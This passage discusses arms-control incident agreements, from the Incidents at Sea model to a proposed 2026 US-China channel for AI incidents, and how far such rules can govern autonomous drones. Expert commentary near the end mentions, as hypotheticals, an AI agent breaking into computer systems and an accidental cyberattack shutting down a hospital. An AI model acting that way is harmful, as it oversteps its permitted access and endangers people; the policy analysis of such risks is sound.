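The agreement's procedures for handling incidents afterwards adapt more easily to learned agents. The two sides exchange information through naval attachés and review the agreement at yearly meetings, where officers could complain about an agent. Its owner could then retrain it or add a limit. Even with human crews, the agreement depends on both governments wanting it to work, and it did not prevent the Black Sea contact of 2023.

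The United States and China agreed in a 2014 memorandum on rules for encounters between their ships, and they added an annex on air encounters in 2015. The memorandum is not legally binding. An accident in April 2001 shows why both sides wanted the annex. A Chinese fighter collided with a US surveillance aircraft near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the US crew to land on the island.

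The air annex assumes human crews more explicitly than the 1972 agreement does. It encourages crews to communicate by radio and tells them to avoid rude language and unfriendly physical gestures. A remote operator can follow the advice about radio if the link works. A learned agent acting without an operator can keep its distance, but a pilot who is unsure what it will do cannot ask it or persuade it to back off.

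### A proposal for autonomous incidents

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Scharre had led the group that drafted the original US directive in 2012. They wanted to reduce accidental escalation and make it clearer how far an autonomous system's behaviour reflected a human decision. They also considered marking autonomous systems and keeping them out of agreed areas.

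For aircraft, such an agreement might set a minimum distance in peacetime, a radio signal that identifies a drone as autonomous, and a standard response to a lost link. It might also give each side a contact who can order the drone away.

A common objection is that an agreement covering drones would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from outside which policy a drone carries, and its owner can load another one overnight. The best reply is that an agreement on conduct can be checked without access to the software, because radar tracks and video can show whether a drone came within 500 feet of another aircraft. They are much less useful for showing whether the approach was a mistake.

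Governments may also refuse to reveal how their drones react. If an opponent knows that a drone always turns away at 300 metres, it can push the drone out of a patrol area by repeatedly flying at it. Supporters can propose that states share only a few peacetime rules and keep combat behaviour secret, which would protect wartime tactics but still let an opponent exploit the peacetime rules. An agreement would also have to forbid deliberately forcing a drone to turn, which again raises the problem of proving intent.

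The third objection is that a government that uses close passes to intimidate others may prefer to remain free to do so. Autonomous aircraft would give it a convenient excuse, because it could order harassment and then blame the software. One answer is to make the owner responsible for the manoeuvre whether a person or an agent chose it. Both sides also gain from avoiding a crisis that neither wants, but Lin-Greenberg's war games suggest that this shared interest may be weaker when only a cheap drone is at risk.

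Despite these objections, a modest agreement that established a minimum distance between aircraft and a working line of contact would be useful, even if neither side ever disclosed its software. Limits on training methods or on an agent's internal design would be much harder to enforce.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China announced a narrower measure after their summit in September 2026. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that a White House fact sheet promised a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

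VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* notes that neither government had explained what counts as an incident, how the announced channel would work or which agencies would use it. Before the summit, the US Treasury secretary had described a proposed system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A collision between military drones could fit that description, but he did not elaborate.

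Outside experts mostly have other accidents in mind. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger for using the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that both governments would first need to make companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Company reports would not help much after a military drone collision, since the armed forces would already know about it.

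EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported on 12 November that the channel was still in development and would cover serious incidents involving each country's superintelligence models. If this unconfirmed report is right, the small neural network that steers a drone may not count as such a model, and the channel might not cover even a serious collision. The two countries' armed forces already have a separate forum for discussing unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, under a 1998 maritime consultation agreement, and they might discuss a drone collision there instead.
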